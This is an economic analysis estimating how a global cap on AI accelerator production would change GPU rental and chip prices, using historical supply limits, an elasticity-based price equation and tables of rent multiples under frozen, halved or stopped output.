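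The DRAM shortage had not ended by December 2026, but price increases were slowing. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports TrendForce's forecasts that prices will rise 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter of 2026 and between zero and 5 percent a quarter in late 2027. If the quarterly forecasts hold, prices at the end of 2027 will be between 19 and 51 percent above their level in the third quarter of 2026.

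### The closest comparison

**How the four markets compare with accelerators**

| Market | Growth of demand | Substitutes | Supply outside the limit | Move to dearer products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips, 1986–89 | Fast in 1988, then weak | Few | American and South Korean makers | Yes |
| Japanese cars | Weak until about 1983 | Many other cars | Japanese factories in America | Yes |
| Taxi medallions | Probably slow | Public transport, car services | Little until ride-hailing | No, all medallions gave similar rights |
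| Memory chips, 2025–26 | Very fast | Few | New factories, after a long delay | Yes |
| Accelerators under a global cap | Very fast so far | Smaller models, more efficient software | Smuggling, non-members, chips below the threshold | Yes, especially if the cap counts chips |

The 2025–26 memory shortage most resembles the first year or two of a global accelerator cap. It affected the whole world, the same AI companies drove demand, and buyers had no large alternative source. The 1986 agreement is closer to a cap in legal form, but it covered only one country's producers. The car and taxi limits also left competitors room to expand.

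GPU rents should rise more slowly than memory prices did, so memory prices would be a poor forecast of them. Buyers of memory compete mainly for newly made chips, whereas renters can use every accelerator already in service. If governments froze accelerator output at its 2026 level, the installed stock would still grow by about 42 percent in the first year, compared with growth of only 4 percent in memory shipments.

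Data centres could also buy memory that would otherwise have gone into phones and computers, which eased the shortage for AI companies. Accelerators have no comparable users outside AI, so under a cap AI companies would mostly have to take chips from one another. Memory manufacturers can respond to high prices by building more factories, and buyers know this. Under a cap on accelerators, new factories could not add to the permitted supply, so the expected slowdown in memory price rises is weak evidence that accelerator prices would level off too.

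## Whether prices would level off or keep climbing

The price rule compares rents with and without a cap on a single date. It does not show whether rents would level off afterwards, because demand for AI, the stock of chips and the software that runs on them all keep changing. If demand grows too fast for new chips and better software to offset, rents keep climbing even if the cap does not tighten.

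### The growth equation

Users want AI services, such as answered questions or finished code, and only indirectly GPU-hours. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, the amount of service obtained from a given amount of computing power. A stock of K then supplies A × K units of service. If a GPU-hour rents for r, each unit of service costs r/A, leaving out the seller's other costs. Demand is

services wanted = D × (r/A)^(−ε)

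where D is the amount users would want at a fixed price per unit of service. Setting this equal to A × K and solving for the rent gives

r = (D/K)^(1/ε) × A^(1 − 1/ε)

Writing g for yearly growth in natural logarithms turns this into a sum:

g_r = (g_D − g_K)/ε + (1 − 1/ε) × g_A

On this scale a doubling in one year is 0.69, a tripling is 1.10 and a sixfold increase is 1.79.

The first term compares growth in demand with growth in the stock of chips. With ε at 0.7, if demand doubles in a year while the stock grows 40 percent, this term alone raises rents by 66 percent.

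The second term covers better software, which raises rents by letting each chip produce more service but lowers them by reducing the price of each unit of service. Suppose efficiency doubles on every chip. With ε = 0.5, users buy twice as much service only if its price falls to a quarter of its old level, so each chip earns half its former income. With ε = 2, the price has to fall only to 71 percent of its old level, so each chip earns 41 percent more. With ε = 1, the two effects cancel.

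If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the second term is about −1.8 at ε = 0.5, which alone would cut rents to a sixth of their level each year, and +0.9 at ε = 2, which alone would multiply them by 2.4. The effect changes sign at ε = 1, and the plausible range is 0.4 to 1.2, so its direction is uncertain. At the central value of 0.7, better algorithms lower rents.

Rents stay flat when g_D = g_K + (1 − ε) × g_A. The table shows how fast demand could grow without raising rents if the stock stopped growing.

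**Yearly growth in demand that would keep rents flat, with a constant stock**

| Elasticity (ε) | Efficiency doubles | Efficiency triples | Efficiency grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1.2 | −13% | −20% | −30% |

In the bottom row, rents would rise unless demand shrank every year. If the stock is still growing, demand can grow proportionally faster without raising rents. In the first year of a freeze at 2026 output, for example, the stock grows 42 percent, which raises the central figure from 1.4-fold to about 2-fold.

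### How fast algorithms are improving

The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, then used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with training compute. They attributed any further rise to better algorithms. On average, the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

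The estimate is very uncertain because results for the three Llama families ranged from 1-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimated 16-fold to 60-fold by tracking the cheapest model to reach each existing level of capability. An older study it cites, covering 2012 to 2023, found only about threefold.

Anthropic's recent statements support the faster estimates but don't add a new one. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on 4 December 2026 that better algorithms accounted for much of the recent gain in capability, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026). The same day, Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training.

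These estimates all concern training, while A in the growth equation mostly concerns running models for users. If developers scale a model's size and its training data together, training compute grows with the square of model size. A sixfold saving in training compute then corresponds to a model about 2.4 times smaller, which is cheaper to run per token by the same factor. Other savings, such as caching, add to this. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the price of a given level of capability fell about 3.4-fold a year, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable working figure for A. At ε = 0.7, it would lower rents by 38 percent a year if demand and the stock did not change.

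### How fast demand is growing

The growth equation can also be used to estimate demand growth from rents. An H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour in December 2025. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*, which lists GPU rents alongside token prices, shows $3.10 on 21 November 2026. The rise is 48 percent, although the two prices come from different sources. If the stock grew 2.6-fold and efficiency threefold, demand at a fixed price per unit of service must have grown about 4.8-fold with an elasticity (ε) of 0.7, 5.9-fold with 0.4, and 3.3-fold with 1.2.

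The same figures show how rents could rise while AI became cheaper for users. If a GPU-hour costs 48 percent more but produces three times as much service, each unit of service costs about half as much. This could also happen for a time under a cap.

Spending data suggest that demand is growing rapidly, though no direct measure exists. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, uses payment records from more than 70,000 companies. In July 2026, AI spending per employee rose 49 percent month over month among the 1 percent of companies that spend the most per employee, and 9 percent at the median company. The usage-weighted price of tokens fell 40 percent between the end of June and mid-August. Flight sees tentative evidence that demand is highly elastic, meaning that total spending on AI rises when its price falls.

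If that were right, ε would be above 1 and better algorithms would raise rents. If the whole 40 percent fall had happened in July and had caused all the extra spending, the elasticity would be about 1.8 for the top companies and 1.2 for the median one. Both figures are probably too high. Spending was already growing for other reasons, such as better coding agents, and it includes subscriptions and rented GPUs as well as tokens. The token price index also falls when customers move to cheaper models, even if no company changes its prices. It dropped about 18 percent in one week in November.

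### Why rents might level off

Under a tight cap, rents would level off only if demand growth slowed sharply. At the central values, demand growth would have to fall from almost fivefold a year to about 1.4-fold a year once the stock stopped growing.

Prices could level off if users run out of valuable things for AI to do. Suppose a company takes two days to draft a contract and eight days to approve it. Even instant drafting would shorten the process by only a fifth, and buying more AI for drafting would not help further. Companies can remove some of these slow steps, which economists call weak links, by reorganising, but that takes years. Demand does not look close to saturated, however. Flight found that since October 2023, monthly AI spending per employee had risen by $6,542 among the top 1 percent of companies and by less than $10 at the median company. Companies near the median have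 hardly started to buy AI, though some may never find much use for it.

Employers will also pay no more for AI's work than the wages it saves, but the most they will pay for a GPU-hour rises as algorithms improve. If one GPU-hour replaces 15 minutes of work by someone who costs $40 an hour, an employer would pay at most $10 to rent it. If better algorithms triple the work done in that hour, the limit rises to $30. Wages would therefore make rental prices level off only if algorithms stopped improving or competition from AI drove wages down.

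Hardware outside the cap would set a firmer limit on prices for some work. Suppose a gaming card below the legal threshold does a fifth of an H100's work on small models and costs 60 cents an hour to own and run. Nobody would then pay more than $3 an hour for an H100 to do a job the card can do. As small models improve, the card can take over more jobs. But it would be a poor substitute in large training runs, where thousands of chips must exchange data quickly. Governments could also extend the cap if makers began selling such cards in large numbers.

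A chip shortage could also slow the improvement of AI itself. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In the model, growth in computing power also drives the discovery of better algorithms, so task length grows in proportion to the growth of computing power. Ho and colleagues' trend implies that task length has been growing about 7.6-fold a year. If developers' computing power grew with the world's stock, freezing chip output at its 2026 level would cut that to about 2.3-fold in the first year, and progress would slow further as the stock levelled off.

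Some algorithmic gains also depend on the size of the training run. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a hypothetical design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a cap kept training runs from growing, developers would miss gains that appear only at larger scales. Davidson guesses that this matters little, given how AI companies probably measure their progress.

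A cap on output would probably not prevent training runs of the present size. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours at 40 percent of peak speed, less than 2 percent of Anthropic's estimated use in the third quarter of 2026. The shortage would mostly affect the experiments that precede training runs. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so fewer experiments would probably mean slower progress.

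Developers might also slow down by choice. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits on how well their models predict text, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such limits would reduce demand for training chips whether or not governments capped output.

Finally, rents could level off because buyers run out of money. If spending on computing power began at 1 percent of world output and rents rose 50 percent a year on a constant stock, that spending would reach 7.6 percent of output after five years and 58 percent after ten. Rents cannot rise that fast for a decade unless AI makes the world economy much larger. Frontier developers would reach their limit much sooner, since they could probably afford only two to four times today's rents without charging customers more.

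### Why rents might keep climbing

Demand is growing so fast that rents could keep rising even if that growth slowed sharply. If the stock stopped growing and demand and efficiency kept their 2026 pace, rents would rise almost sixfold in a year. Developers could not pay such increases for long. But with ε at 0.7 and efficiency tripling each year, rents would still climb about 68 percent a year even if demand growth fell by more than half, to twofold a year.

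Models would keep getting more capable even if developers had no more computing power, and this would add to demand. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 units when training compute also grows. By their conversion, a gain of 0.3 units a year would make the tasks AI can complete about three times as long each year. A model that can work unaided for a day can do jobs that a model limited to an hour cannot, and customers may want to run many such models at once.

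This estimate assumes that algorithms improve as quickly with scarce chips as with plentiful ones, whereas in Whitfill and colleagues' model scarcity slows that improvement. The actual outcome would probably fall between the two results. Developers already have far more computing power than a single training run needs, so progress would not stop when a cap began, but having fewer new chips would limit their experiments.

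Developers can use each algorithmic gain to offer the same model at a lower cost, which raises A, or a better model at the old cost, which raises D. At ε = 0.7, the first choice lowers rents and the second raises them. Frontier developers would probably use much of the gain to build better models, because they compete mainly on capability and customers soon leave an outdated model.

Rental prices would probably keep climbing for the first two or three years of a tight cap. They would level off sooner only if demand slowed abruptly, and weaker progress in AI, the main force that could slow it, would take time to have an effect. After that, financing and alternative hardware would matter more. Prices might then rise only as fast as AI companies could increase their revenue, and fall whenever investors lost confidence. A cap on the number of chips instead of computing power would make a plateau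 more likely, because total computing power would keep growing as chips improved.

### Economic models of scarce computing power

Most economic models of AI assume that it keeps getting cheaper. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) divides the economy into a sector that produces AI capital (software, data and computing power combined) and a sector that uses it. The AI sector uses its own products to become more productive, which lowers the price of AI capital and leads other companies to use more of it. A cap on accelerators would interrupt the hardware part of this process, while software could keep improving.

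Their model can show what scarcity would do if K stands for the capped stock of chips and L for the workforce. Let τ (tau) be the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour, which is high when companies can easily replace one with the other. Adding algorithmic efficiency to their equations gives

rent / wage = constant × A^(1 − 1/τ) × (K/L)^(−1/τ)

With K, L and A all constant, rents rise only as fast as wages, which would in practice be a plateau. If A grows fourfold, rents relative to wages fall to a quarter of their former level when τ is 0.5 and double when τ is 2. The turning point is τ = 1, as in the growth equation. If AI becomes able to do new kinds of work, however, the model's constant rises, and so do rents.

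Bontadini and colleagues' evidence suggests that substitution is still limited. Their estimates are consistent with companies not yet having invested enough in reorganising their work, so cheaper AI has less effect than its price alone would suggest. Under a cap, this limited substitution would help restrain rents at first.

τ might not stay low. In Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons’ Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, it rises as AI improves, because a better model can replace more of what people do. They suggest, as a starting guess, that τ rises by 0.05 for each unit of log growth in effective computing power, which includes the gains from algorithms. With algorithms alone adding about one unit a year, τ would take 20 years to rise from zero to 1. With Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly gains it would take 11.

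Neither date is a useful forecast. Narayanan and Pace acknowledge that starting from zero is an artefact of their formula and that 0.05 could be far off for particular uses. The direction of change matters more than the dates. Better algorithms could lower rents in the early years of a cap, when AI mostly assists workers, and raise them later, when it can replace workers. Under a long cap, rents could therefore hold steady for a few years and then climb again.

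### How expectations act

Expectations affect the purchase price of a chip more directly than its rent. Bontadini and colleagues use a standard formula for the yearly rent an owner must earn:

yearly rent = purchase price × (required return + depreciation + expected fall in price)

Suppose buyers require a 10 percent annual return, depreciation from wear and ageing is 20 percent a year, and the price of new chips separately falls 30 percent a year. A chip that costs $40,000 must then earn $24,000 a year after running costs. If a cap led buyers to expect stable chip prices, the same $24,000 would justify a price of $80,000. If they expected prices to rise 10 percent a year, the chip's price could reach $120,000, triple the original, with no change in its rent.

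The formula also limits how fast buyers can expect chip prices to rise. If they expected a rise of more than 30 percent a year in this example, they could profit by buying chips and storing them, and their purchases would raise the price immediately. Rents have no such limit, because nobody can buy GPU-hours today and use them next year. Everyone could expect rents to triple within a year without that expectation raising rents today.

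Stockpiling would start as soon as companies took a treaty seriously. Suppose governments announce a cap that will start in a year and triple rents from $3 to $9 for at least four years. Under the assumptions used earlier, a new chip with a five-year life is worth $59,000 without the treaty and about $180,000 on the day of the announcement. If buyers gave the treaty a one-in-ten chance, the chip would be worth about $71,000, so even an unlikely treaty could raise chip prices by a fifth.

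The effect on rents before the cap is less certain. Companies that reserved more capacity than they needed would take it off the market and push up spot prices, as some AI start-ups did in 2026. But a company that buys a chip early usually uses it or rents it out, which adds to supply. If early orders raised output by 10 percent in the final year, and that output matched 2026's, the stock would be about 6 percent larger when the cap began, and rents about 8 percent lower, than without the early orders. Factories already near their limits could not produce much more than that. Governments could also weaken the incentive to buy early by counting chips made after the announcement against the first year's quota.

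If companies believe a cap will soon end, rents can fall as well as chip values. A company that needs 1 million GPU-hours for a training project would pay $9 million at $9 an hour, or $3 million if it waited a year and rents returned to $3. It would wait unless the delay cost it more than $6 million. If enough companies postponed projects, current rents would fall. If everyone believed the cap was permanent, companies would have no reason to wait, and if they expected rents to climb further, they would try to finish their projects sooner.

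### Forward curves and compute futures

Silicon Data publishes forward curves for the A100, H100 and B200 up to 36 months ahead, according to 杨, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*. Flight reports that in mid-July 2026 the spot price was above the 36-month rate by about 13 percent for the H100 and 8 percent for the B200.

If a 36-month rate is the average rent that buyers expect over three years, buyers in July expected H100 rents to fall about 8 percent a year and B200 rents about 5 percent. The expected falls may have been smaller, because providers usually discount long commitments. One-year H100 prices had fallen 21 percent a year between 2023 and 2025, so buyers in July seem to have expected chips to stay scarcer than they had been after the first shortage. November's contract prices, by contrast, suggested a shortage of only about a year.

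Futures would make these expectations easier to observe. A futures contract fixes a price now and later pays the difference between that price and a published index. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that the exchange operator CME planned to launch contracts on H100 and B200 rental prices on that date. CME missed the date because the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had not approved the contracts, according to The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*.

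The CFTC extended its review to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). In late October, exchanges were still preparing their contracts, and the CFTC had received more than 100 responses to a consultation (Srinivasan, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*, 2026). CME had complained during the summer that Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026).

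None of these prices shows how a cap would affect rental prices, mainly because traders have little reason to expect one within three years. Suppose traders think an H100 will rent for $3 without a cap and $9 with one, and that a cap has a 2 percent chance. The forward price would then be $3.12, 4 percent higher than if they thought a cap was impossible. In September, two indexes of completed H100 rentals differed by about 25 percent, so nobody could detect such a small effect.

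Forward prices can also differ from the prices traders expect. The price of oil for later delivery cannot rise far above today's price plus the cost of storage, because traders would buy oil now and store it. They cannot do this with computing power. *AI Token Futures Market* compares it with electricity, which is also hard to store. Electricity spot prices have sometimes exceeded 100 times their normal level before quickly falling back, and buyers may pay more than the price they expect to avoid such spikes. A high forward price for GPU-hours could likewise reflect fear of a spike rather than a belief that rental prices will stay high.

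Forward prices would become much more informative once governments had adopted a cap. If rates on three-year contracts were then far above spot rates, that would probably mean buyers expected prices to keep climbing. If the rates were similar, buyers probably expected prices to level off, or gave equal weight to a further climb and an early end to the cap.

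## Estimates for three sizes of cap

At the central elasticity of 0.7, freezing accelerator output at its 2026 level would make rents after one year roughly double what they would have been without a cap. Halving output would make them almost three times as high, and stopping production would make them nearly five times as high. The price rule gives far larger multiples for later years, but most of them imply rents higher than buyers could pay.

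### The method in round numbers

Suppose the world's stock of computing power is 1 and would triple every year without a cap. It grew from a third to 1 over the past year, so annual output is 0.67. Governments freeze output at that level, and no chips retire. After one year the stock is 1.67 instead of 3, so the uncapped stock would be 1.8 times the capped one. The price rule raises that ratio to the power 1/ε, so rents are 3.2 times baseline if ε is 0.5, 1.8 times if it is 1 and 1.3 times if it is 2. After three years the stock is 3 instead of 27, and rents are 81, 9 and 3 times baseline for the same three values of ε.

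The multiple of 81 is calculated correctly, but buyers would reach the limit of their willingness to pay long before prices rose that far. An H100 that would have rented for $3 an hour without the freeze would rent for $243. Even in the favourable example of a coding agent that saves a programmer three minutes per request, a developer could pay only about $106. At $243, buyers as a group would also be spending nine times as much on a ninth of the chips.

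### Inputs for the three caps

The estimates for actual caps use these inputs:

- The cap starts in January 2027 and limits computing power, not the number of chips.
- The installed stock at that point is 53 million H100-equivalents, and 2026 output was 33 million.
- A fifth of the stock retires each year, with or without a cap.
- Without a cap, output would grow 2.5-fold in 2027, twofold in 2028 and 1.5-fold a year after that.
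- Every working chip finds a renter, and every manufacturer obeys the cap.

Both starting figures for 2026 are extrapolations. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a data graphic, puts total shipments for the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If quarterly output then grew 2.5-fold a year, output for 2026 would total 33 million, which matches. This checks the arithmetic more than the data, because the graphic measures chips the same way as Epoch AI and may draw on the same estimates.

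The slowdown after 2027 is a judgement, but the present trend could hardly last five years. Epoch AI finds that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so if output grew 2.5-fold a year, spending would have to grow about 1.9-fold. Spending would then rise from nearly $1 trillion a year to $26 trillion by 2031, more than a fifth of world GDP. On the slower path it would reach about $4.5 trillion.

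**Rents as a multiple of baseline, from the price rule alone**

| Cap | Years | Stock without cap (millions) | Stock with cap (millions) | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output frozen | 1 | 125 | 75 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| | 3 | 459 | 108 | 18 | 4.3 | 2.1 |
| | 5 | 1,148 | 128 | 80 | 8.9 | 3.0 |
| Output halved | 1 | 125 | 59 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| | 3 | 459 | 67 | 46 | 6.8 | 2.6 |
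| | 5 | 1,148 | 73 | 250 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Production stopped | 1 | 125 | 42 | 8.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| | 3 | 459 | 27 | 290 | 17 | 4.1 |
| | 5 | 1,148 | 17 | 4,400 | 66 | 8.1 |

The column for ε = 2 is a lower bound, since the evidence supports values from 0.4 to 1.2. The multiples keep growing even where the capped stock also grows, because the uncapped stock grows faster.

### Rents in dollars

Converting the multiples into dollars requires a forecast of rents without a cap. An H100 rented for roughly $3 an hour in late 2026: the price was $2.74 in one transaction index in October and $3.10 in another in November. November contract prices suggested that buyers expected the shortage to last about a year, so the baseline keeps the rent at $3 through 2027. It then lowers the rent by 21 percent a year, the rate at which one-year contract prices fell between 2023 and 2025.

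For rent to stay flat in 2027, total spending on computing power would have to grow about 2.4-fold, as much as the stock of computing power. That is plausible, because Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Frontier developers could probably pay two to four times today's rent without charging customers more, so the ceiling is $6 to $12. The table applies this ceiling to a freeze with ε = 0.7.

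**Rent of an H100 per hour under a freeze on output**

| | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a cap | $3.00 | $1.87 | $1.17 |
| Price rule alone | $6.20 | $15 | $27 |
| With the ceiling | about $6 | $6–12 | $6–12 |

One large deal gives some support to the lower end of the ceiling. Epoch AI reports that in 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second. The price would be $5.71 an hour per H100-equivalent if Anthropic received only the first site, and $2.85 if the second supplied as much again. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium, but the true price must be below $5.71 because the deal includes part of the second site, so it does not show that a developer would pay $12.

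The upper end also looks hard to reach because renting the whole stock at $12 after three years would cost about $11 trillion a year, a tenth of world output. Some of that money would never change hands, because owners such as Google use their own chips, but they would still forgo what others would pay to rent them. If buyers spent only as much in total as they would have without the freeze, the rent would be about $8 after three years and $10 after five. These are reasonable central estimates, though even they assume that AI becomes a much larger part of the economy.

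Halving output would raise the rent to about $8.80 after one year, within the ceiling. Stopping production would raise it to $14, slightly above it. In later years the price rule exceeds $12 under all three caps, but actual rents would differ. A tighter cap would leave fewer chips, making the marginal use more valuable and pushing rents nearer the top of the range.

A five-year production stop could push rents even higher, to between $20 and $30 an hour, provided that slower progress in AI has not weakened demand. Only 17 million H100-equivalents would remain, and renting all of them at $30 an hour would cost $4.6 trillion a year, close to the $4.1 trillion total under a freeze after one year. But developers would have to charge customers much more. If Anthropic stopped its research and doubled its revenue per GPU-hour, it could pay about 7.5 times today's rent, or $22.50 an hour.

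### The price of a chip

Chip prices would rise by a larger multiple than rents, because a cap would raise rents and also stop them from falling over time. The estimates below again assume a five-year life, 85 percent use, running costs of $0.80 an hour and a 12 percent discount rate.

**Value of a new H100 at the start of 2027**

| Expectation | Value |
|---|---|
| No cap | $34,000 |
| Freeze for one year, then baseline rents | $55,000 |
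| Lasting freeze, rent stays near $6 | $140,000 |
| Lasting freeze, rent reaches $12 in the third year | $250,000 |

The first figure fits known prices well, which supports the baseline. It equals the $34,000 release price that Epoch AI gives for the H100, and lies between recent valuations of used H100s and the per-chip price of new servers. A lasting freeze would make the same chip worth four to seven times as much to a buyer, though the manufacturer might charge less.

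The second row probably understates the value under a short freeze. Factories would need time to make up the lost output, so rents would stay above baseline for a while after the cap ended.

### Which input matters most

The next table takes the freeze case with ε at 0.7 and changes one input at a time. It leaves out the ceiling, which would hide most of the differences in the third year.

**Rents as a multiple of baseline when one input changes**

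| Input | Values | After 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central case | – | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| Elasticity | 1.2 to 0.4 | 1.5–3.5 | 3.4–38 |
| Yearly growth of output without a cap | 1.5-fold to 2.5-fold throughout | 1.3–2.1 | 3.0–16 |
| What the cap limits | Number of chips | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Level of the freeze | Pace of the last quarter of 2026 | 1.7 | 5.6 |
| Retirement rate | 10 to 25 percent | 2.0–2.1 | 7.0–8.5 |

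The estimates depend most on elasticity, which changes the one-year result by a factor of more than two and the three-year result by a factor of 11. A good measurement of how buyers respond to price would therefore improve the forecast more than better data on the chip stock.

The second factor is how fast output would grow without a cap, which matters more the longer the cap lasts. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* (part of a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project) expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year and reach 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, instead of 125 million. With that baseline, the freeze would raise rents by about 50 percent in the first year instead of doubling them.

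The row for a limit on the number of chips assumes that each year's chips are 1.6 times as powerful as the previous year's. AI 2027 forecast only a 1.35-fold improvement each year, which would put rents at 1.7 times baseline after one year and 3.7 times after three.

The phrase "2026 level" is also ambiguous when output is growing this fast. Factories made about 33 million H100-equivalents over the year, but by the last quarter they were producing at a rate of 45 million a year. A freeze at the annual total would therefore require an immediate 27 percent cut in output, which a freeze at the year-end rate would not.

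Retirements would matter much more if production stopped, because nobody could replace the lost chips. If owners kept old chips running longer and only 10 percent failed each year, 31 million H100-equivalents would remain after five years instead of 17 million. With ε at 1, rents would then be 37 times baseline instead of 66.

Even a small manufacturer outside the treaty could also substantially reduce the effect of a production stop on rents within a few years. Huawei made only about 3 percent of the computing power that Voronoi counts for the last quarter of 2025. If it kept producing while everyone else stopped, and its output grew 2.5-fold a year, the world would have about 49 million H100-equivalents after three years instead of 27 million. With ε at 1, rents would then be 9 times baseline instead of 17. Huawei might not manage that growth, because export controls restrict its access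 to advanced manufacturing.

The estimates are also uncertain because they depend on the unit used to measure capacity. Li estimates that capacity for running AI agents has grown faster than computing power. If new chips did 1.8 times as much agent work per H100-equivalent as old ones, a freeze would keep out the most useful chips. After one year, capacity for agents would be 47 percent below baseline, compared with 40 percent for computing power, and the rent multiple would be about 2.5 instead of 2.1.

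None of these changes affects the baseline rent, which matters as much to renters as the multiple. Under the growth equation, rent stays flat in 2027 only if demand grows about 3.3-fold, down from an estimated 4.8-fold in 2026. If demand kept growing 4.8-fold, an H100 would rent for about $5.20 without a cap and $10.60 under a freeze. Sevilla's finding that token demand is outpacing supply is some evidence for this faster growth.

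### Comparison with the recent shortages

The freeze estimate, that rents would double in the first year, is for the average price of computing power. It is therefore more comparable to H100 rents, which rose about 48 percent over nearly a year, than to the B200's spot price, which rose more than fourfold in 2026.

The spot price would also rise further than the average under a freeze. If ε is 0.7 and, as assumed earlier, long contracts cover 80 percent of the surviving pre-freeze chips, renters without such contracts would pay about three times the baseline rent, or $9 an hour. The B200's price rise in 2026 also partly corrected an unusually low price, since in late 2025 it rented for only slightly more than the slower H200.

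The main difference is that the freeze estimate compares rents with a baseline, while the 2026 increase is a change over time, during which the stock grew about 2.6-fold. To compare the two, suppose governments had frozen output in January 2026 at its 2025 level. Factories would have delivered 13 million H100-equivalents that year instead of 33 million, and the stock would have reached 33 million instead of 53 million. With ε at 0.7, rents would have been about twice as high as without the freeze. An H100 that rented for $2.10 in December 2025 would have rented for around $6.10 in November 2026, instead of $3.10.

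A freeze in 2027 would therefore raise rents from $3 to about $6, a larger increase than the 2026 shortage caused, even though the calculation assumes slower growth in demand. If demand grew as quickly as in 2026, rents would rise much more.

Rents might also reach that level well before the end of the year. Six months into a freeze, the stock would be about 20 percent below baseline, but buyers would have had little time to adjust. With an elasticity of 0.25 to 0.5, rents would already be 1.5 to 2.4 times baseline. The lag in installing chips would delay the rise by three to six months. Rents could then jump and hold steady for a time, as buyers' efforts to economise offset the growing shortfall.

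### Published forecasts

There appear to be no published estimates of accelerator or rental prices under an output cap or a production halt. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and Al Ramiah and colleagues propose production quotas. Both proposals focus on rules, verification and enforcement.

Some forecasts for an uncapped market come from sellers. Akash Network, a marketplace for cloud computing, predicts that rents on newer chips could rise by roughly 10 to 20 percent in 2027. It starts from median posted prices for 17 GPU models at 69 providers and expects the increases to appear first in the newest chips and in contracts for 2027 delivery. New capacity and falling prices for older chips would push rents down.

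If that forecast also applied to the H100, the baseline rent would be $3.30 to $3.60 after one year instead of $3, and a freeze would raise it to between $6.80 and $7.40. Akash benefits when customers expect higher prices and reserve capacity early. Its forecast still suggests that a flat baseline is not obviously too low.

Buyers also seem to react to the prospect of losing supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's A800 Compute GPU Price Jumps 20% on Export Fears* reports that rumours of an American export ban raised the Chinese price of Nvidia's A800 from about $12,400 to $15,000 in two weeks. Given the chip values above, a 3 to 6 percent chance of a lasting global freeze would be enough to raise the price of an H100 by 20 percent. The comparison is loose, because Chinese buyers faced the loss of a particular product and were already short of computing power.
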